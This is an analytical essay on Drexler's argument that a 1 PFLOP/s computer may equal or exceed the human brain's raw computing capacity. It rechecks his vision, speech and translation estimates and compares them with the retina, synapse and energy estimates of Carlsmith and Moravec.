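# Drexler's argument that a 1 PFLOP/s computer may match the human brain's functional capacity

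## What Drexler claimed and how the method works

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil both tried to estimate when available hardware would be "equivalent" to a human brain. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, returned to the problem while at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) compared the computation a machine needs for a narrow task, such as recognising objects in photographs, with the share of the brain that a similar task would occupy. He concluded that a computer performing 10^15 operations per second probably has at least as much raw computing capacity as a human brain. A laboratory could buy such a computer in 2017 for about $150,000.

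### How strong the claim is

Drexler measures computing speed in petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s), or 10^15 floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP without the "/s" is a count of operations, not a speed.

Drexler's wording shifts over a few pages. In the title he only asks whether 1 PFLOP/s systems could exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity", and in the summary he says that they "may". His central statement is firmer, saying it seems likely that such machines "equal or exceed the human brain in raw computation capacity". In the conclusion he puts the machine's capacity at roughly ten times the brain's or more, based on estimates that he presents as his own judgment of what is plausible.

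Drexler's claim is best judged in its "equal or exceed" form. That form needs a ratio of only one, so if the true ratio were ten, his estimates of the brain's share could be ten times too high and the claim would still stand. In 2023, Drexler revisited the report and restated the claim in terms of *inference* capacity, meaning the capacity to run a trained AI model rather than to train it. He also stated explicitly that the software must be capable and well optimised. The restatement is clearer than the original but hardly weaker, because the 2019 method had already set long-term learning aside.

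In the rest of the report, Drexler argues that advanced AI is likely to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing bounded tasks, and that one of these services will develop further AI. The collection could then have general and even superhuman ability without any single machine mind pursuing its own goals.

Hardware matters to this thesis because it governs how suddenly things would change. Drexler separates competence (how well a system does its tasks, and how many kinds it can do) from throughput (how much work it gets through in a given time). Suppose someone wrote software with fully human competence in a world where the best affordable computer had a hundredth of the brain's capacity. Work that takes a person three days would take the machine most of a year, and people would have time to adjust while hardware improved. If affordable computers already had ten times the brain's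 capacity, the same software would outpace people from its first day. The usual name for this second situation is a *hardware overhang*: computers powerful enough for human-level AI are already there before the software is. Drexler thinks an overhang is what we should expect. (Strictly, spare capacity buys more work per hour. Whether it also finishes a single job sooner depends on how well the job can be split across processors.)

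### The reference machine and what a petaFLOP/s costs now

Drexler's reference point was the 2017 version of NVIDIA's DGX-1 computer, rated at 960 teraFLOP/s (0.96 PFLOP/s). NVIDIA's *Essential Instrument of AI Research* (2017) lists eight V100 graphics processors and a power rating of 3,200 watts, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Volta-Powered DGX-1 And DGX Station AI Supercomputers Debut At GTC 2017* (2017) gives the price as $149,000. Drexler rounds these figures to 1 PFLOP/s and $150,000. For comparison, he puts a high-end gaming graphics card of the same year at about 0.01 PFLOP/s and the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer at about 100 PFLOP/s.

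A FLOP/s rating means little without the precision of the numbers involved, because a chip can do many more operations per second on shorter numbers. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. According to TOP500, which ranks the world's supercomputers, the DGX-1's 960 TFLOP/s rating refers to matrix arithmetic that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Drexler's 1 PFLOP/s is therefore roughly a 16-bit figure.

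The cheapest machine now sold under the petaFLOP label is the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that NVIDIA rates at "up to 1 petaFLOP" using FP4, a 4-bit format (*DGX Spark*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*, that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, though the rating still counts them. The price has been rising, which is unusual for computing hardware. NVIDIA raised it from $3,999 to $4,699 in its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026), citing a shortage of memory chips. By October 2026 the same model, with 128 GB of memory, cost $6,950, according to 李's Chinese-language report, *英伟达推出64GB版DGX Spark，内存砍半，4999美元起售，128GB版涨价至6950美元*. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, reported that a version with half the memory starts at $4,999.

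Compared with $149,000, these prices suggest that a petaFLOP/s has become twenty to thirty times cheaper since 2017. Most of that drop comes from the change in precision. As a rule of thumb, the rated speed of NVIDIA's chips doubles each time the number of bits halves, and sparsity doubles it again. A DGX Spark would therefore run at about an eighth of a PFLOP/s at 16 bits, and matching the 2017 machine on paper would take eight of them, which would cost $40,000 to $56,000. The like-for-like fall in price therefore looks closer to threefold or fourfold, though this is a rough estimate and chips built for data centres may well do better.

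The right precision depends on the software. If a model works just as well after its developers round its numbers to 4 bits, then a 4-bit petaFLOP/s is a fair measure of what the machine can do with it. The comparison is invalid if it counts the computation a task requires in 16-bit operations but the machine's capacity in 4-bit ones.

A computer's performance also depends on how fast it can move data. 李 gives the DGX Spark's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the processor, as 273 GB per second. A model that filled 64 GB of memory could therefore pass through the processor only about four times a second, however fast the processor was. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in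 AI work, but assumes for his estimates that memory and bandwidth are adequate. Drexler instead handles the problem through the design of his method.

### A ratio of two ratios

Many estimates of brain capacity rely on converting biological activity into computation, for example by assigning a number of FLOP to each signal that crosses a synapse (a junction between nerve cells). Drexler considers such conversions dubious, so he makes comparisons only between machines or between brains. He treats both the brain and the AI software as black boxes, without asking how either works.

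Drexler starts with a narrow task that an AI system already does about as well as people do. He takes published figures for the computing needed for each piece of work, such as an image or a sentence, and multiplies by the number of pieces a person gets through in a second. The result is the *machine-task cost*, in FLOP/s. Dividing it by 1 PFLOP/s gives the fraction of the reference machine that the task would occupy at human speed. Drexler writes this fraction as f_PFLOP. It can also be called the "parity share", because machine and brain would have equal capacity if the task took up the same fraction of a brain.

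To measure the brain's side of the comparison, Drexler uses *immediate neural activity*, or INA, which informally means all the brain activity that could currently be applied to tasks, excluding the formation of long-term memories. The *task share*, f_INA, is the fraction of a brain's INA that a neural system would need to do the machine's task. For example, if the machine only labels photographs, the task share covers only the labelling, even though a person who glances at a photograph also takes in the mood of the scene and may remember a similar one.

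The capacity ratio R is then the task share divided by the parity share:

R = f_INA ÷ f_PFLOP

If a task occupies 1% of a brain and 0.1% of the machine, the brain has room for a hundred such tasks at once and the machine has room for a thousand. The machine therefore has ten times the brain's capacity, so R is 10.

The table uses an invented task that requires 1 TFLOP/s and so has a parity share of 0.001. Brain scans don't measure the task share directly, so the table gives results for a range of guesses.

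| Share of the brain the task would need (f_INA) | Capacity ratio (R) | Implied capacity of a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 TFLOP/s |
| 1% | 10 | 100 TFLOP/s |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 PFLOP/s |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10 PFLOP/s |

R is easy to read backwards. One early reader online took Drexler's "ratio is ~10 or more" to mean that an AI system needs 10 PFLOP/s or more to match a brain. That would be the bottom row of the table, where R is 0.1. Drexler's claim belongs in the second row or above. It means that the 1 PFLOP/s machine has the capacity of ten brains, so matching one brain takes about a tenth of a PFLOP/s. The two readings differ by a factor of a hundred and lead to opposite conclusions about whether the hardware already exists.

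The comparison also partly accounts for memory bandwidth. Drexler argues that because the AI system performs its task on real hardware, and the reference machine is broadly similar hardware, the ratio between them reflects the limits of that hardware at least approximately. This seems reasonable for computers with a similar balance of arithmetic and memory, but less so when one machine has far more arithmetic per byte of bandwidth than the other.

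Nearly all of the method's uncertainty lies in the task share, f_INA. Drexler acknowledges that no neural system does the same task as a machine, and that even the early stages of vision are entangled with attention and feedback from higher areas, so any value of f_INA is partly a judgment about what should count. He argues that even a bad estimate can have bounds, so he invites readers to choose the lowest task share they find plausible, based on neuroscience, introspection or plain judgment, and check whether it is still above the parity share. If it is, the machine's functional capacity exceeds the brain's even by the reader's own estimate. A reader who rejects the conclusion would have to hold that a range of seemingly substantial tasks in vision, speech and translation each take up an implausibly tiny part of the brain.

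Drexler also thinks his figures understate his case. He estimates task shares from the volume of the relevant areas of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), which treats all brain tissue as equally active. But the brain activates some regions more than others depending on the task, which is why functional brain imaging is informative. A highly active region accounts for more of the brain's current activity than its size suggests, so volume understates the task share, and with it R. He compares this selective activation with "mixture-of-experts" networks, AI models in which a managing component switches on only the parts that a given input needs. Such a design can make a model's capacity 100 to 1,000 times larger with little increase in the computing it uses. How closely the brain resembles these networks is an open question, and he does not estimate the size of the correction.

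Scaling up from a single task to the whole brain also assumes that computers could do the rest of the brain's work with a similar amount of computing per unit of activity. If planning or social judgment needs far more computing per unit of brain than labelling pictures does, then R for the labelling task is a poor guide to the whole brain. To guard against this, Drexler repeats the comparison for several different tasks and checks whether the answers agree.

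### What the claim leaves out

Software is the largest omission from Drexler's argument, which doesn't predict when suitable programs will exist. Without one, even a machine with ten times the brain's capacity would do nothing of interest. The comparison also excludes long-term learning. A brain learns and performs with the same tissue, often at the same time, whereas developers usually train an AI model once and then run as many copies as they like, so the computation used for training has to be considered separately. Readers who think learning is a large part of what the brain's capacity is for will therefore find the claim less significant.

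Drexler does not say that 1 PFLOP/s would be enough to simulate a brain neuron by neuron. That is a different problem, and it could take vastly more computing without affecting his argument, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computing than doing the sums.

This difference recurs throughout the literature, and Carlsmith names the main approaches. A *functional* method, such as Drexler's, starts with a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate and scales up from the computing power those systems use. A *mechanistic* method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's cells and their signals in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. A *physical-limit* method starts with the brain's energy use and calculates the most computing that the laws of physics would allow with that energy.

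Carlsmith is wary of the word "equivalent." In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he imagines someone who wants to build a brick bridge but has only a steel one to study. This person can sensibly ask how many bricks would be enough to do the steel bridge's job, but asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to makes no sense until someone says what the comparison is for. Carlsmith therefore estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, without claiming that this is the brain's own figure or the minimum needed. Drexler's R does express an equivalence, but a fairly well specified one, since it always refers to a stated task at a stated speed. The equivalence becomes vaguer when Drexler moves from those tasks to the "raw computation capacity" of the whole brain.

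## Evidence from vision, speech and translation systems

Drexler applied his method to a Google image classifier, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, and Google's translation software, all well known when he wrote. Computing requirements here are in GFLOP/s, or billions of operations per second. A PFLOP/s is a million GFLOP/s.

| Task and speed | Machine-task cost | Parity share (f_PFLOP) | Drexler's task share (f_INA) | R | Implied capacity of a brain |
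|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, ten a second | 10 GFLOP/s | 0.001% | 0.1% (1% of a visual cortex that fills over 10% of the brain) | 100 | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Transcribing speech in real time | 1 GFLOP/s | 0.0001% | 0.1% (10% of areas that fill over 1% of the brain) | 1,000 | 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Translating one sentence a second | 100 GFLOP/s | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 10^13 FLOP/s |

Drexler does not give the last column, which is 1 PFLOP/s divided by R. Carlsmith lists the same values for speech and translation but says he did not vet them.

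### Checking the machine costs

The original papers do not give these costs in FLOP/s, so a reader has to work them out, which is easy for vision. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, a network designed to use 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image, and the paper's layer-by-layer counts add up to that total. A multiply-add is two operations, and chipmakers count it as two when they rate their hardware, so the network needs about 3 GFLOP per image, or 30 GFLOP/s at ten images a second. That is three times Drexler's figure and cuts R from 100 to about 33.

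A bigger problem is deciding which version of the system to compare with a human. The 1.5 billion figure is for one network processing one crop of the picture once. Its top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label was not among its five highest-ranked labels, was 10.07%. The version that won the 2014 ImageNet competition reduced this error to 6.67% by averaging seven networks over 144 crops of each picture, which took 1,008 times as much computation. Processing ten images a second would then take about 30 TFLOP/s, and R would be 0.03. If the comparison requires the winning system's accuracy, and Drexler's task share is accepted, the 2017 machine had about a thirtieth of a brain's capacity.

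Drexler's number was too low for the paper he cited but about right for what programmers could do soon afterwards. A year after that paper, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) reported 5.6% error with a single network using 5 billion multiply-adds per image, which works out at 100 GFLOP/s and an R of 10. In 2020 Carlsmith cited EfficientNet-B2, which had about 5% error and needed only 1 GFLOP per image, or 10 GFLOP/s. The computing needed for the task fell about three-thousandfold in six years while accuracy slightly improved. This suggests that any such estimate based on the software of its day will tend to overstate how much computing a task needs.

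For speech, Drexler's figure looks too low by a factor of five to ten. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) doesn't report the computation needed per stream, but it says the best English model has 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model processes audio three frames at a time, or about 33 steps per second at the usual 100 frames a second. If each step uses every parameter in one multiply-add (two operations), the model needs 100 million × 2 × 33, or about 7 GFLOP/s. Some layers reuse their parameters within a step, which adds a little more.

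The training figures support the same estimate. Twenty passes through 11,940 hours of speech amount to about 860 million seconds of audio, and training on a second of audio takes roughly three times as much computation as transcribing it. At 7 GFLOP/s, the total is about 18 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations), which fits the "tens of exaFLOPs" that Amodei and colleagues report. At 1 GFLOP/s, it would be less than 3 exaFLOP. With the corrected figure, R for speech is about 140 instead of 1,000, much closer to the other two results.

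This count leaves out a table of about 850 million short word sequences that Deep Speech 2 uses to decide which transcription is most likely. In one configuration, the table cut the share of words the system got wrong from 14.93% to 9.52%. It requires hardly any arithmetic, but it uses memory and look-ups, which FLOP/s don't measure.

Drexler's translation figure holds up better. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network in which each layer holds eight 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, or about 8.4 million numbers. Each fragment of the source sentence passes through nine such layers. Each fragment of the translation passes through eight, then through a final layer that scores 32,000 possible next fragments. The system also works on several candidate translations at once. For a sentence of 30 fragments, this takes roughly 30 GFLOP with four candidates and 65 GFLOP with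 ten, compared with Drexler's estimate of 100 GFLOP. His rate of one sentence a second also overstates human speed, since people take several seconds just to say a sentence of ordinary length.

However, counting arithmetic operations ignores the time hardware spends waiting for data, which can be large, as Google's timings show. A server with two processors took about 0.21 seconds per sentence. Two processors of that kind could do perhaps 3 TFLOP/s at their peak, so the server could have done about 600 GFLOP in the time it took to do some 30 GFLOP of useful work. The same model ran 2.3 times slower on a graphics processor with a higher peak speed, partly because the search for the best translation kept moving data between chips. Drexler argues that comparing machines with machines accounts for memory limits. It would if his figures measured machine time, but they are closer to counts of operations.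 Using the machine time that translation took would reduce R from 100 to about 16.

None of these corrections brings R below 1, with the exception of the 1,008-fold vision system that later networks made obsolete.

### What "human-comparable" meant

Carlsmith traces the human benchmark for image classification to just one annotator, whose five guesses included the correct label for 94.9% of the pictures. The test also suits machines because it uses 1,000 fixed categories, many of them dog breeds. The performance of image-recognition networks fell by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the usual regularities. A much larger model later recovered a good part of the loss and reached 80% top-five accuracy, using about 100 times as much compute as EfficientNet-B2. People also handled altered images better than networks did, although the networks beat them by more than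 five percentage points on unaltered images shown for a fifth of a second.

Amodei and colleagues compared their speech recogniser with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Two workers transcribed each clip, replaying it as often as they liked, and the better transcript counted. The recogniser made fewer errors on three of four sets of clearly read speech. People did better on all four groups of accents, though only just for Indian English. They did much better in real background noise, getting 11.84% of words wrong while the recogniser got 21.79% wrong. Drexler's statement that the system "can approach or exceed human accuracy" is fair for clean recordings.

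Machine translation had not matched human translation. Google's raters scored human and machine translations of 500 sentences for each of six language pairs on a scale from 0 to 6, and the human translations scored higher for every pair. The gap was small from French to English (5.404 against 5.343) and larger from English to Chinese (4.987 against 4.594). The sentences were isolated and fairly simple, and came from Wikipedia and news sites. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), a competing firm's paper, called the description "almost indistinguishable" from human translation "strong but also very vague", because its meaning depends heavily on which humans and which kind of evaluation are meant.

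*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined parity more strictly, as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. But Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, found that raters preferred human translations more strongly when judging whole documents than single sentences. Some mistakes are hard or impossible to spot without the surrounding text.

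These shortcomings weaken Drexler's argument less than they first seem to. The task share covers only the machine's task, so a mediocre machine translator should be compared with whatever part of a brain could translate equally badly. The ratio therefore makes sense even if the machine performs worse than a person. But this makes the task share harder to guess, because no region of the human cortex translates sentences one at a time without using the surrounding text.

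### How much depends on the task share

Drexler thinks it would be hard to argue that the part of early vision that resembles an image network takes up more than 10% or less than 0.1% of the brain. The next table applies those bounds to each vision system and gives the share of the brain at which R falls to 1.

| Vision system, at ten images a second | Top-5 error | Cost | R if the share is 0.1% | R if the share is 10% | Share at which R = 1 |
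|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, one network and one crop | 10.07% | 30 GFLOP/s | 33 | 3,300 | 0.003% |
| GoogLeNet, winning entry | 6.67% | 30 TFLOP/s | 0.03 | 3.3 | 3% |
| Inception network of 2015 | 5.6% | 100 GFLOP/s | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | about 5% | 10 GFLOP/s | 100 | 10,000 | 0.001% |

Drexler's own example is at the bottom of his range. At his compute estimate of 10 GFLOP/s, a sceptic would have to argue that the task uses less than 0.001% of the brain. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so that share is only a million cells, about as many as carry signals from one eye to the brain. The share would have to be below 0.0007% for speech, using the corrected estimate, and below 0.01% for translation, using Drexler's estimate.

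Drexler puts the visual cortex at about 20% of the brain in one passage and at over 10% in another, which changes R by a factor of two at most. The choice of measure matters more. Drexler uses volume, while Carlsmith uses neurons and estimates that the visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's total. Around 80% of neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with only about a tenth of its volume, so the cortex's share is smaller by neuron count. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, switching from volume to neurons would divide R by ten.

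No experiment measures the task share, but brain recordings give some idea of the overlap. Networks trained only to label pictures account for about half of the predictable variation in the firing of neurons in monkeys' visual areas, both in V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, and in later visual areas. Units in the networks' early layers also respond to edges and lines at particular angles, much as V1 neurons do.

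Carlsmith uses the V1 recordings to make a rough estimate. In about half of the neurons, the image explains around 28% of the variation in firing, and the networks can predict about half of that. Counting the remaining neurons as zero gives 7% overall. V1 has some 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons, so 7% of it would be 0.02 to 0.2% of the brain, a range that includes Drexler's 0.1%. R would then be between 20 and 200 with Drexler's compute figure, and between 2 and 20 with the compute used by the 2015 network. This is encouraging for Drexler but far from decisive, because predicting a neuron's activity is different from performing its function. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording pointed out to Carlsmith that one could explain half the variation in a computer's transistors while understanding almost nothing about what the computer does.

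### Objections to the comparison

Machine and brain are most alike in the early extraction of visual features and less alike at higher levels. Drexler handles the mismatch by asking for bounds on the task share, but Carlsmith doubts that bounds are always available. He asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. This question may have no true answer, in which case even "at least a millionth" would be unfounded. If image networks relate to the visual cortex as wheelbarrows do to horses, then using a "conservative" lower bound does not make the estimate safe.

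This seems too pessimistic for early vision, where machine and brain detect some of the same features in the same pictures. It is more convincing for translation. Drexler's 1% is meant to cover vocabulary, syntax and idiom "but not broader understanding", and he admits that the two may not separate cleanly. He supports his figure by citing a multilingual version of Google's system that seems to represent a sentence's meaning independently of any particular language. That suggests the machine does something fairly deep, but it doesn't show how much of a brain would be doing the same.

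A related difficulty is that the visual cortex does much more than process the current image. In mice, activity in V1 varies with the animal's movements and with where it thinks it is in a virtual maze. V1 also fills in missing parts of a moving image, and its neurons keep learning, whereas an ordinary classifier's parameters stay fixed after training. Drexler accepts that this kind of entanglement makes the part of vision that resembles machine vision hard to separate out or measure. His example assumes that this part needs about 1% of the visual cortex, which leaves 99% for everything else. The objection lowers R only if the other work takes up more than 99%.

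The choice of examples is harder to defend. Drexler could only compare tasks that machines already did fairly well in the 2010s, and those may be tasks that need unusually little computation on a computer. Mental arithmetic shows how much this could distort the result. Multiplying two long numbers takes a great deal of neural activity, but a computer can do it in one FLOP. If the task occupied 1% of someone's brain for ten seconds, R would be 10^14, which is an absurd basis for estimating the brain's capacity.

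Carlsmith's response to that example helps Drexler. Brains evolved under strong pressure to spot food and predators, but not to multiply, so object recognition is a much fairer test. Drexler does not discuss the selection problem directly. He comes closest when he argues that a sceptic must explain away several different tasks at once. Vision, speech and translation are quite varied, but all three were selected in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three randomly chosen abilities would be.

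The choice of task matters even within vision. Labelling a whole picture takes far less computation than finding and outlining each object in it. EfficientDet-D7, a leading system for the latter task in 2020, used about 300 GFLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. At ten images a second it would need 3 TFLOP/s, so R would reach 1 only if the task occupied at least 0.3% of the brain, or 3% of the visual cortex if that makes up a tenth of the brain. That share is still plausible, but it no longer leaves a comfortable margin.

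### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Carlsmith made his own version of the vision comparison. He started with EfficientNet-B2 processing ten images a second, or 10 GFLOP/s, which almost exactly matches Drexler's starting point. He then chose two numbers that he describes as very much made up. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to tasks like image classification while a person is doing them. The other is how much more computing a network would need to classify images as well as people do in every respect, including on unfamiliar pictures.

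| Estimate | Share of visual cortex | Share of the whole brain, by neurons | Extra computing for fully human performance | Capacity of a whole brain | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10^13–10^14 FLOP/s | 10–100 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10^15–10^16 FLOP/s | 0.1–1 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 0.003–0.03 |

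The last column restates Carlsmith's results in Drexler's terms. The 2017 machine comfortably exceeds the brain's capacity in the low case, equals it at best in the middle case, and falls far short of it in the high case.

Carlsmith allows a factor of ten for finer resolution because the eye sends the brain about a million channels of information, while a typical classifier takes in 150,000 values. The factor of 100 is the extra compute used by the larger model that did better on ObjectNet. The factor of 1,000 includes another factor of ten for further improvements, a number he says he "basically just pulled" out of thin air and does not regard as an upper limit.

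He gave this exercise little weight, even less than he gave his estimates from counting synapses. He had not looked deeply into how much computation fully human performance would take, he knew that other vision tasks take far more than classification, and he was unsure that the share of the cortex was a meaningful quantity. He argued that anyone who put the brain's capacity well above 10^17 FLOP/s would have to believe that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about 0.1% of the computation needed to do the work of 1% of V1. He took this as a weak sign that his estimates from synapses were not far too low.

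In the middle case, Carlsmith assigns the task 1% of the visual cortex, as Drexler does. Counting neurons instead of volume accounts for up to a factor of ten of the difference between their estimates, and the remaining factor of 100 is the allowance for fully human performance. Whether that allowance belongs in the calculation depends on what the 1% represents. If it is the share a brain would need to label pictures only as well as EfficientNet-B2, the computation the machine actually uses is the right figure and Drexler's R of 100 stands. If it is the share people really use to recognise things, including from odd angles and in strange lighting, the estimate must also include the computation a machine would need to match that robustness. Drexler's definition requires the first reading, but evidence from living brains fits the second more naturally, because brains never do the machine's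 version of the task.

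## Evidence from the retina, synapses and energy use

Estimates based on the visual cortex are less reliable because nobody knows quite what it is doing. Neuroscientists understand the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, much better. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up from the retina to the whole brain, and Drexler uses the result to check his own estimate.

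### Moravec's retina estimate

A cable of about a million nerve fibres runs from each retina to the brain. Each fibre carries signals about one patch of the image, showing where the light differs from its surroundings or has just changed. Moravec counts this as a million edge or motion detections per image, at about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take

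10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. If an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, as Drexler assumes, R is about 10.

Moravec also checked his figure against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. The comparison adds little support for his figure, because an efficiency of a third or a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible.

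Drexler raises R from 10 to over 100 because he presumes that a typical piece of brain has less immediate neural activity than an equally large piece of active retina. He offers no measurement for this tenfold adjustment, and figures that Carlsmith takes from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar don't support it. According to those figures, the brain weighs about 4,000 times as much as the retina and uses about 4,000 times as much energy, so a gram of retina uses about as much energy as a gram of brain.

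The same figures still lead to a high R, because they imply that the retina is much larger than Moravec thought. An eyeball is about 2.4 centimetres across and the retina lines most of the inside, but he describes the retina as less than a centimetre square. With a brain-to-retina ratio of 4,000 instead of 100,000, the brain needs only 4 × 10^12 instructions a second and R is 250.

### Neurons or volume

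Moravec had not always scaled by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he used the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations a second. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the answer to 10^14. (The older figure implies 10,000 times as many neurons in the brain as in the retina. The counts in his 1998 paper, 100 billion and 100 million, differ by a factor of only 1,000 and would give 10^12.)

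In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whether computing power was really what had held AI back. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg, who later studied brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, questioned Moravec's use of the retina to estimate the brain's computing power. He wrote that the retina is highly optimised, fairly uniform and necessarily flat, whereas the cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that could do far more computing. He also thought that differences in tissue made it impossible to compare the two by volume.

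Sandberg preferred to count neurons. He estimated that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 of them, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". But multiplying the retina's 10^9 instructions a second by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10^12 to 10^13 for the brain, so Moravec's figure would be ten to a hundred times too large. The correction raises R to between 100 and 1,000.

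A second calculation by Sandberg suggests that matching the brain would take more computing power. He treated the cortex as about 10^8 columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them, each carrying 100 spikes per second (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to each other). At one instruction per spike, that is 10^16 instructions per second, which gives an R of 0.1.

Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same materials and energy, so it should maximise computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He conceded that the retina might do more computing per unit of volume than average brain tissue because vision matters so much, or less because the retina has to be transparent. He rejected counting spikes altogether, arguing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". Drexler's method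 depends on the same principle.

### Networks that imitate retinal cells

Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to a wide range of light levels and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Newer estimates therefore use neural networks trained to predict the spikes of retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve.

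Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a three-layer network to predict how salamander retinal ganglion cells respond to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, while the cells' own repeated responses had a correlation of about 0.8 with each other. Carlsmith calculates that a version covering 2,500 cells would need about 22 GFLOP/s, or roughly 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. Batty and colleagues (2017) built a network that captured about 80% of the explainable variation in primate ganglion cells' responses at around 10^8 FLOP/s per cell. By comparison, Moravec's estimate works out at 1,000 FLOP/s per cell. For a retina with a million ganglion cells, the two networks' figures imply totals of 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s.

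| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Brain, from Moravec's retina | Brain, from the 2019 network | Brain, from the 2017 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3–10^4 | 10^12–10^13 | 10^16–10^17 | 10^17–10^18 |
| Volume or mass | 4 × 10^3–10^5 | 4 × 10^12–10^14 | 4 × 10^16–10^18 | 4 × 10^17–10^19 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 10^5–10^6 | 10^14–10^15 | 10^18–10^19 | 10^19–10^20 |

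Every estimate based on Moravec's figure for the retina gives an R of at least 1, and every estimate based on the networks gives an R of 0.1 or less. Whether 1 PFLOP/s is enough therefore depends on how much computation it takes to match the retina, not on whether the result is scaled up to the brain by neuron count or by volume. If the brain is 4,000 times the retina, matching the retina could take 250 times as much computation as Moravec estimated before R fell to 1.

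Carlsmith treats the network results as only weak evidence for a higher requirement. Nobody had shown that networks this large were necessary, and he was very unsure how they would scale to a whole retina. For the 2017 network, he assumed that each cell needs its own copy, which overstates the compute required if cells can share one. He also noticed that the 2019 network uses 22 GFLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels, while EfficientNet-B2 uses 10 GFLOP/s to classify ten much larger colour images a second, and presumably has to detect edges along the way. Part of the difference is that the retinal network runs 100 steps a second. But much of it probably comes from the task, since reproducing a cell's exact output is harder than extracting the same information from a picture.

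### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives more weight to his mechanistic estimate, which starts with the brain's signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he estimates that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

Many older estimates assumed that neurons spike about 100 times a second. Carlsmith uses a much lower rate, mainly because of evidence about the brain's energy use. One study he cites calculated that an average of just 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

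The simplest model needs one FLOP per spike. When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent this with one addition. For his upper figure Carlsmith allows 100 FLOP. Sarpeshkar budgets 40 for the way the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the rest leaves room for other complications. The result is

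10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s,

so R lies between 100 and 0.01. These operations need little precision. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would do, half as many as in the rating of Drexler's reference machine.

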